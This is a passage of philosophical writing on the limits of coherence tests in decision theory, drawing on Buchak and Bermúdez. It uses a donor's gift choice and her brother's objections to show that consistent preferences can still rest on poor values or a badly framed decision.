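No weighting of the original scores supports the brother's preference for the mixed programme, so his preference is coherent only if he may count "leaving one value with almost nothing" as bad in itself. Whether he may do so depends on what it is reasonable to care about, which checking for coherence can't determine.

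The test also gives little guidance on a choice that is unlike any other. Buchak reports Bermúdez's argument that if decision theory requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent, it can't restrict what she does in novel situations. The donor may inherit money only once. She could invent similar cases and ask what she would do in them, but she would be answering with nothing at stake, and she might adjust her answers to fit the gift she already prefers. It would help if she wrote down her credences and a range for the exchange rate before working out which gift they support.

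Finally, someone can be coherent and have terrible values, or leave out something important. Even if the donor forgets that she promised her aunt to protect the forest, her figures for the clinic may be consistent. She would also pass the test if it never occurred to her to divide the money. Bermúdez thinks that a normative theory should assess whether an agent has set up her decision properly. Buchak suggests that setting it up badly might be a different fault from irrationality in the decision theorist's sense. In that case, the donor needs someone like her brother, who knows about the promise and can ask why it isn't in the table.
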